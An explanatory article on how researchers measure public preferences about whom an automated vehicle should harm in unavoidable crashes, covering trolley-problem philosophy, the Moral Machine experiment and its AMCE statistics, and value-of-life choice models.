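# Measuring public preferences about harm in unavoidable accidents involving automated vehicles

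## What an unavoidable-accident dilemma is and why the public is asked about it

Software, not a human driver, controls how an automated vehicle moves. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail as it nears a crossing. It can only stay on course and kill a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. This is an unavoidable-accident dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone and the choice affects who is harmed or how badly. Researchers have presented such dilemmas to the public in surveys, online games and driving simulators to find out how people think a vehicle should trade off one harm against another.

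With the brakes gone, the software still controls the steering. It can also estimate the likely outcome of each option within milliseconds, as *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) points out, and it can apply a policy that people worked out beforehand through research, debate and legislation. A human driver has a fraction of a second and a partial view, which is why we seldom blame a driver who chooses badly. It is less clear how much the software could know about the people in front of it. Detecting that a person is in the road is easier than detecting that the person is a doctor, but survey scenarios often stipulate such facts. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by writing no rule for it, because "always stay in the lane" is itself a rule, and following it in the case above would kill the pedestrian every time.

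### The trolley and footbridge cases

The dilemma predates automated vehicles. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on the track ahead and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

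Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them and are generally weaker. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict with each other and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and Foot did not think that the argument about the driver applied to the judge.

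Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this account with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley from the five onto the one. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die, while one who throws the switch kills someone. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it plain that he may throw it. She thought it equally plain that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones. Perhaps the difference is that the surgeon uses the healthy patient to save the five, whereas the bystander could save them even if the side track were empty. Thomson found this explanation promising but too simple.

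In the footbridge case, a person stands beside a stranger on a bridge over the track. Pushing the stranger off the bridge will stop the trolley and save the five. In the psychological studies that Sütfeld and colleagues review, most people say they would pull the lever in the trolley case, but only a minority say they would push the stranger. The utilitarian choice is the one that leaves fewer people dead or does less total harm, which in both cases means acting. A deontological answer starts from individual rights and can hold that killing a person is wrong even when it would save five others.

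The automated vehicle with failed brakes is closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's bystander, since the vehicle itself does the killing either way. Under Foot's principle of least injury, the vehicle should hit one person rather than five, but the principle doesn't settle whom to hit when there is one person on each side. Much of the survey research studies cases with equal numbers and varies details such as the people's ages or whether a pedestrian had the right of way. One might also refuse to choose between the two sides. Thomson mentions in a footnote that the philosopher John Taurek might want the driver to flip a coin even with five people on one side and one on the other.

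### Two theories of how people answer

Psychologists have proposed two theories to explain why people pull the lever but refuse to push. Sütfeld and colleagues summarise both, and later experiments with automated vehicles draw on them. Joshua Greene and colleagues hold that two mental systems compete. An intuitive, emotional system reacts against breaking a rule and favours deontological answers, while controlled reasoning favours utilitarian ones. In their account, pushing a stranger takes bodily force and makes his death the means of rescue, so it provokes a stronger emotional reaction than pulling a lever does, and fewer people overcome that reaction.

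Fiery Cushman objects that both processes must involve thought as well as feeling, and instead distinguishes a process that evaluates actions from one that evaluates outcomes. The action-based process gives an act in a given situation a value learned from past experience. We have learned that pushing people is bad, but most of us have learned no such thing about pulling levers. The outcome-based process uses a model of the world to predict what each act will lead to, and values the act accordingly. It favours saving five people in both the trolley and footbridge cases. The action-based process conflicts with it only in the footbridge case, where saving the five requires pushing someone rather than pulling a lever.

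On both Greene's and Cushman's theories, time pressure should make utilitarian answers rarer in driving experiments, at least where the two processes conflict, because the process that favours such answers is slower. Their predictions about vividness can differ. On Greene's account, a more upsetting scene should produce fewer utilitarian choices. On Cushman's, it could produce more, if seeing the victims draws attention to the outcome and away from the act. Turning a steering wheel also looks more like pulling a lever than pushing a man, so Cushman's action-based process may produce little aversion to it. It would be unwise to expect too much of either theory, and Sütfeld and colleagues themselves think a comprehensive account of moral judgment is a long way off.

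### How the vehicle case differs

Foot's driver makes his own decision once, on the spot, whereas an organisation sets an automated vehicle's rule in advance, perhaps years before the crash, and installs it in every vehicle of the fleet. The moral question is therefore about a policy. The size of the fleet also matters. To use illustrative figures, an event that one car would meet once in ten thousand years of driving would happen about a hundred times a year in a fleet of a million cars. A slight bias against one group of road users, which nobody could detect in a single crash, would be repeated wherever the fleet drives.

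The other large difference is uncertainty. In the tram case the deaths are stipulated to be certain, although Foot remarked that in real life they hardly ever would be, because the man on the narrow track might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and cling on. Software always has to work with probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what it should do when it must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a human, and the trolley and footbridge cases offer little guidance on that.

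Most of the time nobody needs to be hurt, but the vehicle still distributes risk, for instance when it overtakes a cyclist. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues count this everyday division of risk as part of the same moral problem in *The Moral Machine experiment*, their 2018 report on an online game that collected some 40 million answers to accident dilemmas. They accept that it is extremely hard to estimate how often true dilemmas occur, but argue that people need to agree on a rule for them beforehand, however rare they are.

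Large fleets of automated vehicles are already on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). State data show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu was running robotaxis in 30 cities by October, some of them only for testing (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Elsewhere the technology is at an earlier stage. London's first public service began in September with safety drivers and authorisation for 15 vehicles (Hürriyet Daily News, *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*).

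### Why researchers ask the public

One reason to ask the public is that automated vehicles can reduce the number of crashes only if people buy them, ride in them and tolerate them on their streets. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how a vehicle should resolve dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the solution and stayed with conventional cars. They write that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy, but that policymakers should know what resistance to expect. On this view, a preference survey helps predict that resistance.

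This is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is rather thin. Acceptance does not follow automatically from safety. Nusca reports that Waymo says its cars, over more than 270 million driverless miles, have been involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that strong safety data have not brought the industry more public trust. So far, however, the disputes have been about ordinary competence rather than whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone. Slotkin's main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, though nobody was hurt. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to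 get around police cars that were slowing traffic. A dilemma rule that people found repugnant might well provoke a backlash, but these incidents did not involve one.

The other reason is that people who are exposed to a risk should have a say in it. A pedestrian did not buy the vehicle, agree to its terms of service or choose the city where the company launched. If the software favours one person over another, that pedestrian has as much at stake as the passenger. Awad and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that such decisions "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists", but the reason they give is mostly about acceptance again. The argument from exposure would hold even if everyone would accept the vehicles whatever rule they followed.

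The two reasons also call for different evidence. A company worried about acceptance needs to hear from likely customers and from anyone who might organise against it, and it could respond to an unpopular rule by explaining it better. Someone who thinks people exposed to the risk deserve a say needs to hear from all of them, including children's parents, the elderly and others who may never play an online game. Even then, answering a questionnaire may not amount to having a say.

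### Four things an answer may measure

Even if the public is worth consulting, the choice of question matters, because at least four different questions could be asked about the case of the failed brakes.

| What the answer measures | A question that asks for it |
|---|---|
| What a person would do | You are at the wheel. Which way do you steer? |
| What a person judges right | Is it morally acceptable to swerve? |
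| What a person wants programmed | Which rule should every automated vehicle follow? |
| What a person would buy | Would you buy a vehicle that follows this rule? |

People may answer differently when asked what is right, what they would do, and what they would buy. Sütfeld and colleagues report that earlier studies of trolley-type cases found fewer utilitarian choices when the wording was "I would do" than when it was "it is acceptable to", and they see intriguing evidence that moral judgment and moral behaviour are distinct. Purchases could differ even more. Without contradicting himself, a father might think it right for a car to sacrifice its one passenger to save two pedestrians, want that rule in every car in the country, and decline to buy such a car for his daughter, which would matter to a manufacturer.

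Which of the four a researcher should measure depends on the reason for asking. A researcher forecasting sales needs the last, and one who wants to give the public a say in the rule seems to need the third. Sütfeld and colleagues measure the first. They argue that no moral intuition holds in every context, and that a vehicle's decisions should therefore be based on what humans do in the same situation, which is why they put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car. But a driver may regret a split-second swerve for years, and part of the appeal of setting a rule in advance is that nobody has to decide that quickly.

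Studies do not always separate the four. Awad and colleagues built a game in which they ask players what the self-driving car should do. Players click on the outcome they prefer, and the researchers present the results as data on how citizens would want vehicles to resolve dilemmas. A player could take the task as a question about right and wrong or as a vote on a rule, and the click would not show which.

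## Estimating preferences from millions of random accident scenarios

Awad and colleagues opened their online game, the Moral Machine, to the public on 23 June 2016. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they intended it as a companion survey to a paper published that day, and that the website crashed after thirty minutes. By 20 December 2017, when the published data end, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

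An ordinary survey can establish whether people would rather save many lives than few, or the young rather than the old. But combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of possible scenarios, and no respondent will judge more than a handful, so the researchers could use a very large number of responses. A game that people play for fun and share with friends can collect them, but the researchers do not choose who plays.

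### How the game builds a dilemma

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The player sees two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving. In each picture, one group dies and the other lives. The program draws one to five characters for each group from a cast of 20. The cast includes adults, children and elderly people of both sexes, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

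A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six features of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. The groups in the remaining dilemma are completely random. The program also randomises three features of the situation: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. These nine factors give about 26 million distinct scenarios, not counting the completely random dilemmas.

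The rules for pairing characters affect what the results mean. For an age dilemma, the program matches each character with someone of the same gender and a different age: a boy with a man, a man with an elderly man, or a boy with an elderly man. It then puts all the younger characters on one side, so "the young" in the results are sometimes ordinary adults. For a dilemma about numbers, the program puts identical characters on both sides and adds extra ones to one side. A player might have to choose between a woman and a boy on one side and a woman, a boy and a doctor on the other. This is about the mildest form of the numbers question, because the larger group contains a match for everyone in the smaller one. Players could face a choice between two children and three pensioners only in a completely random dilemma.

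### The average marginal component effect

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many features of the options at random to estimate the effect of each feature on choice. Political scientists use the method to study voting. They show people pairs of invented candidates who differ in age, party, education and so on, and estimate from the choices how much each attribute helps or hurts. *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which most such studies now report. In accident dilemmas, the AMCE is the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over the mix of all other features.

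Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a set of lecture slides, gives a compact formula. Suppose that each group has three features, A, B and C, and that A is either 1 or 0. The second group's features are A′, B′ and C′. Then

$$\text{AMCE}_A = E\{\,Y_i([1BC],[A'B'C']) - Y_i([0BC],[A'B'C'])\,\}$$

Here Y<sub>i</sub> equals 1 if person *i* spares the first group rather than the second, and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the braces compares the person's choices in two scenarios that differ only in feature A of the first group. E denotes the average over the first group's other features, the second group's features, and the people answering. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent definition and counts the AMCE among the quantities that conjoint researchers most often target.

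No respondent answers both contests, but randomisation makes up for this because, over millions of dilemmas, the younger and older groups face the same mix of lanes, signals and barriers. Awad and colleagues turned each dilemma into two rows of data, one per group, marked each row as spared or not, and ran a simple linear regression of that outcome on the feature of interest. The coefficient on that feature is the AMCE. They weighted the rows because the program showed scenes without a crossing signal more often than scenes with one.

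The method assumes that a player's answer does not depend on which dilemmas came before or on which option appeared on the left. Both assumptions seem to hold well enough. The researchers estimated the effects separately for each of the thirteen dilemma positions in a session, and separately for left and right, and found very similar results. Players also saw a summary of their choices after each session, which might have changed how they played the next one. When the researchers analyzed only first sessions, the direction and order of the effects did not change.

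Averaging over "the mix of all other features" is more questionable, because the result depends on the mix. Suppose being young raises a pedestrian's chance of being spared by 0.6 when everyone crosses legally but by only 0.2 when the young person is jaywalking. The AMCE of youth is then 0.4 if half the scenarios involve a young jaywalker and 0.56 if a tenth do, even though respondents' preferences are the same. Imai warns researchers not to use uniform mixes without justification, and notes that the mix is irrelevant only if features do not interact. The Moral Machine's mix came from the needs of the experiment and is unrelated to how often such accidents happen.

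### What an effect of 0.49 means

The AMCE for age is 0.49. One might read this as "49% of people would spare the young" or "the young are spared 49% of the time", and both readings are wrong. It is a difference between two probabilities. In the age dilemmas a younger group always faces an older one, and the player always spares exactly one of them. If the younger group survives with probability *p*, the older group survives with probability 1 − *p*, so

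$$p - (1 - p) = 0.49, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = 0.745.$$

Players therefore spared the young in about 74.5% of young-against-old pairs. The weakest of the nine effects, a 0.06 preference for staying on course, likewise means that players chose to stay on course 53% of the time and to swerve 47% of the time.

Some researchers avoid the confusion by reporting marginal means, which are the probabilities that people choose an option with a given feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint survey of 14,239 people about AI regulation, uses them for its main results, partly because they are better suited to comparing subgroups. For age in the Moral Machine, the marginal means would be 74.5% for sparing the young and 25.5% for sparing the old.

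The table lists the nine effects from strongest to weakest.

| Players tended to spare | Rather than | Which pairs the estimate uses |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | Equal numbers on each side |
| More characters | Fewer characters | The same group with and without extra members |
| The younger | The older | Matched characters of the same gender |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | Pedestrians on both sides |
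| Higher status | Lower status | Executives and homeless people |
| The fit | The large | Athletes, average adults and large people |
| Females | Males | Each female and her male counterpart |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | Scenes with no crossing signal |
| Whoever survives if the car stays | Whoever survives if it swerves | All scenes |

Awad and colleagues single out the first three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, although the preference for the young conflicts with official German guidance, which rules out distinctions by age. They also estimated from the completely random dilemmas that a lone girl's probability of survival was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's, and a lone cat's was 0.16 lower. Players were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

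The order of the nine effects depends partly on the pairing rules. The program almost never set one young group against another, and Awad and colleagues expected that adding such pairs in equal proportion would halve the age effect, because when both groups are young, a young group is spared half the time whatever players think about age. A young group's overall chance of being spared would fall from 74.5% to about 62%, an older group's would rise to about 38%, and the AMCE would drop to roughly 0.245. The effects for gender, fitness, status and species would shrink in the same way. Those for legality, passengers and staying on course would grow, because players facing two similar groups have little else on which to base a choice. The effect of numbers would not change. Legality, now fourth, might well rank above age. The Moral Machine's finding that people care more about age than about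 jaywalking therefore applies to a set of scenarios in which every age dilemma sets the younger against the older.

### Why an average effect is not a majority

An AMCE can even point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer, because it reflects how consistently people spare a group as well as how many people favour it. For example, if 60% of people spare group A in 55% of the cases they see and the other 40% never spare it, group A survives in 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of cases and its opponent in 67%. The AMCE is −0.34, which could be read as strong public hostility to A, even though most people slightly prefer to spare it.

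Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen even when every respondent has consistent preferences. Imai reproduces their example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mainly about party and, within a party, prefer the man. The other two care mainly about gender and prefer women. If every candidate faces every other once, each of the first three voters gives the men four wins and the women two, while each of the last two gives the men one win and the women five. The men win 14 of their 30 appearances and the women 16 of theirs, so the AMCE of being male is −2/30, or −1/15, even though three of the five voters would choose a man over a woman of the same party.

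According to Imai, nobody disputes the mathematics. Defenders of the AMCE, including its inventors, reply that it measures the average change in a candidate's vote share, which is what students of elections usually want to know. That is a good answer for elections but a weaker one for automated vehicles, because vehicle policies are not chosen by their share of clicks across random match-ups. A regulator deciding whether to let cars favour children would presumably want to know how many citizens support that, which the AMCE does not measure.

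The age result does support a weaker conclusion about how many players lean towards the young. Players without that leaning spare the young at most half the time, and the others can spare them at most every time. An overall rate of 74.5% therefore requires at least 49% of players to lean towards the young, with each player weighted by the number of answers he or she gave. This does not quite guarantee a majority, but the true share is probably higher, because 49% would be enough only if those players never chose the old. The same reasoning guarantees only that at least 6% of players lean towards staying on course.

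Averages over groups have the same limitation. Awad and colleagues compared subgroups of the 492,921 players who completed a survey about themselves, and found that none of six characteristics (age, gender, education, income, politics and religion) reversed any of the nine effects. For example, men and women both favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. The researchers conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers. That seems too quick, because conservatives and progressives could have nearly identical averages while each group contained a large minority with the opposite preference. Most players answered too few dilemmas to find out, since each session has two per feature.

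### Three clusters of countries

The researchers then computed the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised the scores so that each factor counted equally, and grouped the countries by Ward's method. Ward's method starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. This produces a tree, which Awad and colleagues divided into three large branches.

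The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Far Eastern countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern players also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other players did. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences between pedestrians and passengers, or between people crossing legally and illegally. The same clusters appeared when the researchers included only players who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

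To check these clusters, Awad and colleagues divided the tree more finely, into nine clusters, and compared them with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values. If we label each cluster with its most common cultural group, about 59% of countries match their cluster's label. That is far more than random grouping would produce, but the match is loose. For instance, Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar share a cluster with the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

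Standardising also exaggerates the contrasts between countries. The effect of age ranges from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.6 across countries, which means that players spared the younger side in about 70% of pairs at the low end and 80% at the high end. Countries differ mainly in how strongly they favour the young. These differences still attract a lot of interest, and *SimBench* (2025) uses the answers, grouped by country, to score how well language models simulate people.

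Awad and colleagues also examined which national characteristics correlate with these preferences. Players from individualistic countries, where the culture emphasises the distinct value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving more lives (a rank correlation of 0.5 across 87 countries). They also favoured the young more (0.43), which the researchers link to respect for older people in collectivistic cultures. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who cross illegally, though this correlation was weaker (0.3 across 122 countries). The researchers suggest that people who see rules broken every day, often without punishment, become more tolerant of jaywalkers. That is plausible, but rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers do not try to identify causes.

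### Who played, and what the scenarios left out

The players were self-selected. According to *Behind the Paper*, the project's own account, the game was very popular on Japanese Twitter and the Russian-language network VK, and press coverage brought spikes of visitors. Of those who completed the survey, about 70% were men, and most were graduates in their twenties or thirties. The "global" effects are averages over all players, so countries with many players, such as the United States and Russia, count for more. Researchers could instead weight countries by population, or equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India. Awad and colleagues regard each choice as defensible and open to criticism.

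The standard error of 0.0008 on the age effect measures how much the estimate would vary if the same kinds of people played again. It does not measure whether those people represent the public, so an estimate from 39 million answers can be very precise and still misstate the public's preferences.

The researchers defend their sample in three ways. They reweighted the American players to match the US census on age, gender, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. They also point out that people interested in driverless cars are the most likely to adopt them early. Their main argument is that the results fit what other researchers already know about the world. Countries that are culturally similar to the United States also resemble it in the game (a correlation of 0.49), and economic indicators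 predict the answers, neither of which would have happened if players had clicked at random.

The correlations with individualism are good evidence that the game measures something real, but much weaker evidence that the levels are right. If people who play online games were ten percentage points more likely to spare the young than other people in every country, every national estimate would be too high, but the correlations would not change. Reweighting doesn't fix this, because it assumes that 60-year-old women who played resemble 60-year-old women who didn't. The researchers concede that this is a strong assumption and that policymakers should not treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

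The scenarios also leave out uncertainty. The car identifies children and doctors with certainty, and everyone in its path dies. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Adding even three levels of probability would have multiplied the 26 million scenarios again. The estimated effects therefore apply only when people are correctly identified and sure to die. A player who would save a girl rather than a man might choose differently if there were a 60% chance that the smaller figure was a girl, or if the man were certain to die and the girl might escape with a broken leg. An AMCE from the Moral Machine can't be used to estimate how much these changes would matter.

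### A test on a more representative sample

Researchers can check some of this by surveying a selected sample. For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) asked 1,317 Swedes about a related dilemma in spring 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting answers. They drew the sample from a large online panel and stratified it by gender, age and education. In the dilemma, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either continue into the rock and kill its passengers or swerve into the other lane and kill the pedestrians there. Each respondent made ten choices, with one to five people on each side.

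When the pedestrians were adults crossing lawfully, respondents spared them in 78% of choices. The share fell to 61% when they were crossing on a red light and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old children. This broadly representative sample favoured lawful pedestrians and children, as the Moral Machine's players had.

The overall preference for sparing pedestrians was the second-weakest effect in the Moral Machine but is very strong in Habla and colleagues' Swedish study. Part of the reason may be that the Swedish car always spares the pedestrians by staying on course, so anyone reluctant to swerve also chooses to spare them, whereas the Moral Machine randomised which group the car would hit if it did nothing. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the Moral Machine's players cared little about staying on course. Habla and colleagues changed both the story and the sample, so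 their result cannot show which of the two made the difference.

Each Swedish respondent answered ten versions of one dilemma, so the survey can also show how consistently individuals chose. With lawful adult pedestrians, 67% of choices between groups of different sizes were utilitarian, but only 24% of respondents made the utilitarian choice every time. Another 53% always spared the pedestrians, however many passengers had to die. Someone who saw only the pooled choices might have concluded that the typical Swede wants to save the larger group.

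A survey of one country cannot test the differences between the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, so the evidence for those differences still comes from the Moral Machine's volunteers.

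## Giving each potential victim a single value

The AMCE of youth measures how much being young raises a potential victim's chance of being spared, on average. The simplest model for predicting a more specific choice, such as between a boy in one lane and a dog in the other, is a value-of-life scale. It gives each potential victim one number and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. If the boy's number is higher than the dog's, the model predicts that people will usually spare the boy, and that they will do so more reliably when the gap is wider.

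Such a scale might appeal to engineers. A list of 18 potential victims contains 153 pairs, but the software would need only 18 numbers, which anyone could inspect, and could compare any two victims by subtraction. Sütfeld and colleagues think this simplicity could help to win public trust. But the scale is useful only if people's choices can be represented by a single value for each victim, which is a substantial assumption.

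### Not the value of a statistical life

Economists use a similar phrase, "the value of a statistical life", for a different quantity, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose a new guard rail lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. If each would pay $142 for it, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. This is the current figure for a base year of 2025 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

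In this example, people put a dollar value on a small change in risk rather than choosing between two victims, and US agencies generally apply one figure to everybody. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried an exception in 2024, with guidance that valued under-18s at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the doubling relied on only four surveys and that the value attached to a person would halve on their eighteenth birthday. A value-of-life scale, by contrast, isn't measured in money and is meant to rank potential victims. If it had one entry for "child" and another for "adult", a person's value would still change abruptly on a birthday.

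### Turning choices into values

Sütfeld and colleagues estimated a value-of-life scale from the choices of 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, who drove a simulated car down a two-lane suburban road. An obstacle appeared in each lane, and drivers could not brake. They had four seconds to choose a lane, or one second in a separate block of trials. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. In some trials, one lane was empty instead. Drivers had no reason to hit the only obstacle in these trials, so the researchers used them to estimate how often people made mistakes. Drivers hit the obstacle 2.8% of the time.

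The researchers dropped one participant who had misunderstood the task and three whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. The other 101 made nine choices each under the four-second limit, or 909 in all. Removing people because their choices contradict a model makes the model look more accurate, but removing three people can't have changed the results much.

The scale is a logit model, in which the log-odds of choosing an option equal a weighted sum of its features. The probability that the driver ends up in the left lane, and hits whatever is there, is

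$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-X}}, \qquad X = v_R - v_L + s\,w_s + w_b$$

Here v<sub>R</sub> and v<sub>L</sub> are the values of the right and left obstacles. The term s·w<sub>s</sub> accounts for the car's starting lane, and w<sub>b</sub> for any general preference for one lane. The more valuable the right obstacle is relative to the left one, the larger X becomes and the more likely the driver is to go left.

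In the four-second condition the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's 2.12. Put the man in the left lane and the boy in the right, and ignore the two lane terms. Then X = 2.76 − 2.12 = 0.64, and

$$P(\text{the boy is spared}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.64}} = 0.655.$$

The model therefore predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. A gap of 0 would give 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

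The predictions depend only on the gaps between values, so adding ten to every value would leave them unchanged. It therefore makes no sense to say that the boy is worth 30% more than the man. For the same reason, we can't use these values to work out how many goats a driver would hit to save one person. Like an AMCE, a gap depends on both how consistently people choose and how many of them lean each way. We can't separate the two with these data, because Sütfeld and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and a typical participant met each obstacle only once in the four-second block.

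### Three models of the same choices

To test whether single values are good enough, Sütfeld and colleagues compared three models. The pairing model has a separate parameter for each of the 153 pairs. It can represent any pattern of choices, even one in which the boy is usually spared over the man, the man over the woman and the woman over the boy. The obstacle model is the value-of-life scale just described, with 18 values, one of them for the empty lane. The category model has only five values, for the empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups of humans and animals, so it gives a boy and a man the same value. Each model also has the two lane terms, which brings the totals to 155, 20 and 7 parameters.

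The researchers judged the models in two ways. In ten-fold cross-validation they split the choices into ten parts, fitted the model to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The other measure, the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), penalises a model for each parameter it uses:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices people actually made. Lower is better. With 909 choices, each parameter costs about 6.8 points. The last two columns of the table split each published BIC into its two parts.

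| Model | Parameters | Correct predictions | BIC | Penalty (k ln n) | Misfit (−2 ln L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 1349.1 | 1055.9 | 293.2 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 556.8 | 136.2 | 420.6 |
| Category | 7 | 91.2% | 497.2 | 47.7 | 449.5 |

The pairing model fits the data best but predicts worst, because it had only about six trials for each pair. If all six drivers happened to spare the goat rather than the boar, the model gave that choice a probability close to 1. The obstacle model predicts slightly better than the category model, but the category model has the better BIC.

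Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional scale can adequately capture the ethical decisions people make in real life. They had also expected distinctions within a category, such as a person's age, to matter, but they reject that hypothesis because giving each potential victim a separate value had no advantage over giving each category one value.

### What 91% accuracy proves

An accuracy of 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the choices were easy. Seventeen obstacles in four categories give at least 28 pairs within a category, which leaves at most 125 pairs that cross categories or include the empty lane. Many of these set a person against an animal or an object. A rule that ranked the categories, always predicted those 125 pairs correctly, and picked at random for the other 28 would be right about 91% of the time. Real drivers also sometimes press the wrong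 key, and the category model without either lane term scored 86.4%. The high accuracy is mostly evidence that people would rather hit an object than an animal, and an animal than a human, which few would have doubted.

The hard cases are pairs within a category, where individual values helped very little. They raised accuracy from 91.2% to 91.6%, or about four more correct predictions out of 909. This doesn't show that drivers cared equally about all humans. The thirteen extra parameters reduced the misfit by 29 points, while thirteen useless ones would typically reduce it by about 13. The BIC prefers categories because it adds a penalty of 89 points for the extra parameters, and 909 choices spread over 153 pairs are too few for the better fit to offset that. Sütfeld and colleagues expected more data to show differences within categories.

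Their next study supported that expectation. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, ran two experiments with far more choices between people, and the second left out animals. Participants spared children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10%, and women and girls in about 60%. Age influenced the choices most in both experiments. The participants, mostly undergraduates, don't represent the public, but the result is enough to reject the idea that people choose as if every human had the same value.

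Unlike the earlier model, the 2019 model also had separate parameters for each participant. Participants agreed closely on how much gender should count, but much less on how much age should. Using a single scale for all participants therefore hides more disagreement about age than about gender.

### Do people's choices fit on one line?

A value-of-life scale makes a prediction that researchers can test without knowing any of the values. If people usually spare A over B, and B over C, they should spare A over C even more often, because the two gaps add up. For example, the boy's lead of 0.64 over the man and the man's lead of 0.33 over the woman imply that the boy leads the woman by 0.97, which gives him a 72.5% chance of being spared over her.

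The pairing model doesn't have to follow this pattern, and its estimates broke it in the four-second condition. They ranked the goat above the boar and the boar above the deer, but the deer above the goat. No three numbers can reproduce such a cycle. The cycle is weak evidence against the scale, though. If drivers had no preference among the three animals, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a cycle would occur a quarter of the time. A typical driver also saw the goat only once under the four-second limit, so hardly anyone can have made all three comparisons. The cycle therefore describes the drivers' pooled choices, and not necessarily the preferences of any one driver.

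The pairing model's 135 additional parameters reduced the misfit by 127 points, which is roughly the reduction we would expect if they captured nothing systematic. This is mild evidence in favor of the scale, but with six trials per pair the comparison is rough and could easily miss a departure from the scale that affected only a few pairs.

One such departure may involve men and women. The man's value was 2.12 and the woman's 1.79, so the scale predicts that drivers will hit the man in 41.8% of direct comparisons. They hit him in four of five trials. Even if the prediction were correct, drivers would hit him in at least four of five trials about one time in ten, and in an experiment with 153 pairs we should expect several results that unlikely. Sütfeld and colleagues treat the result as a lead for further research, which seems right.

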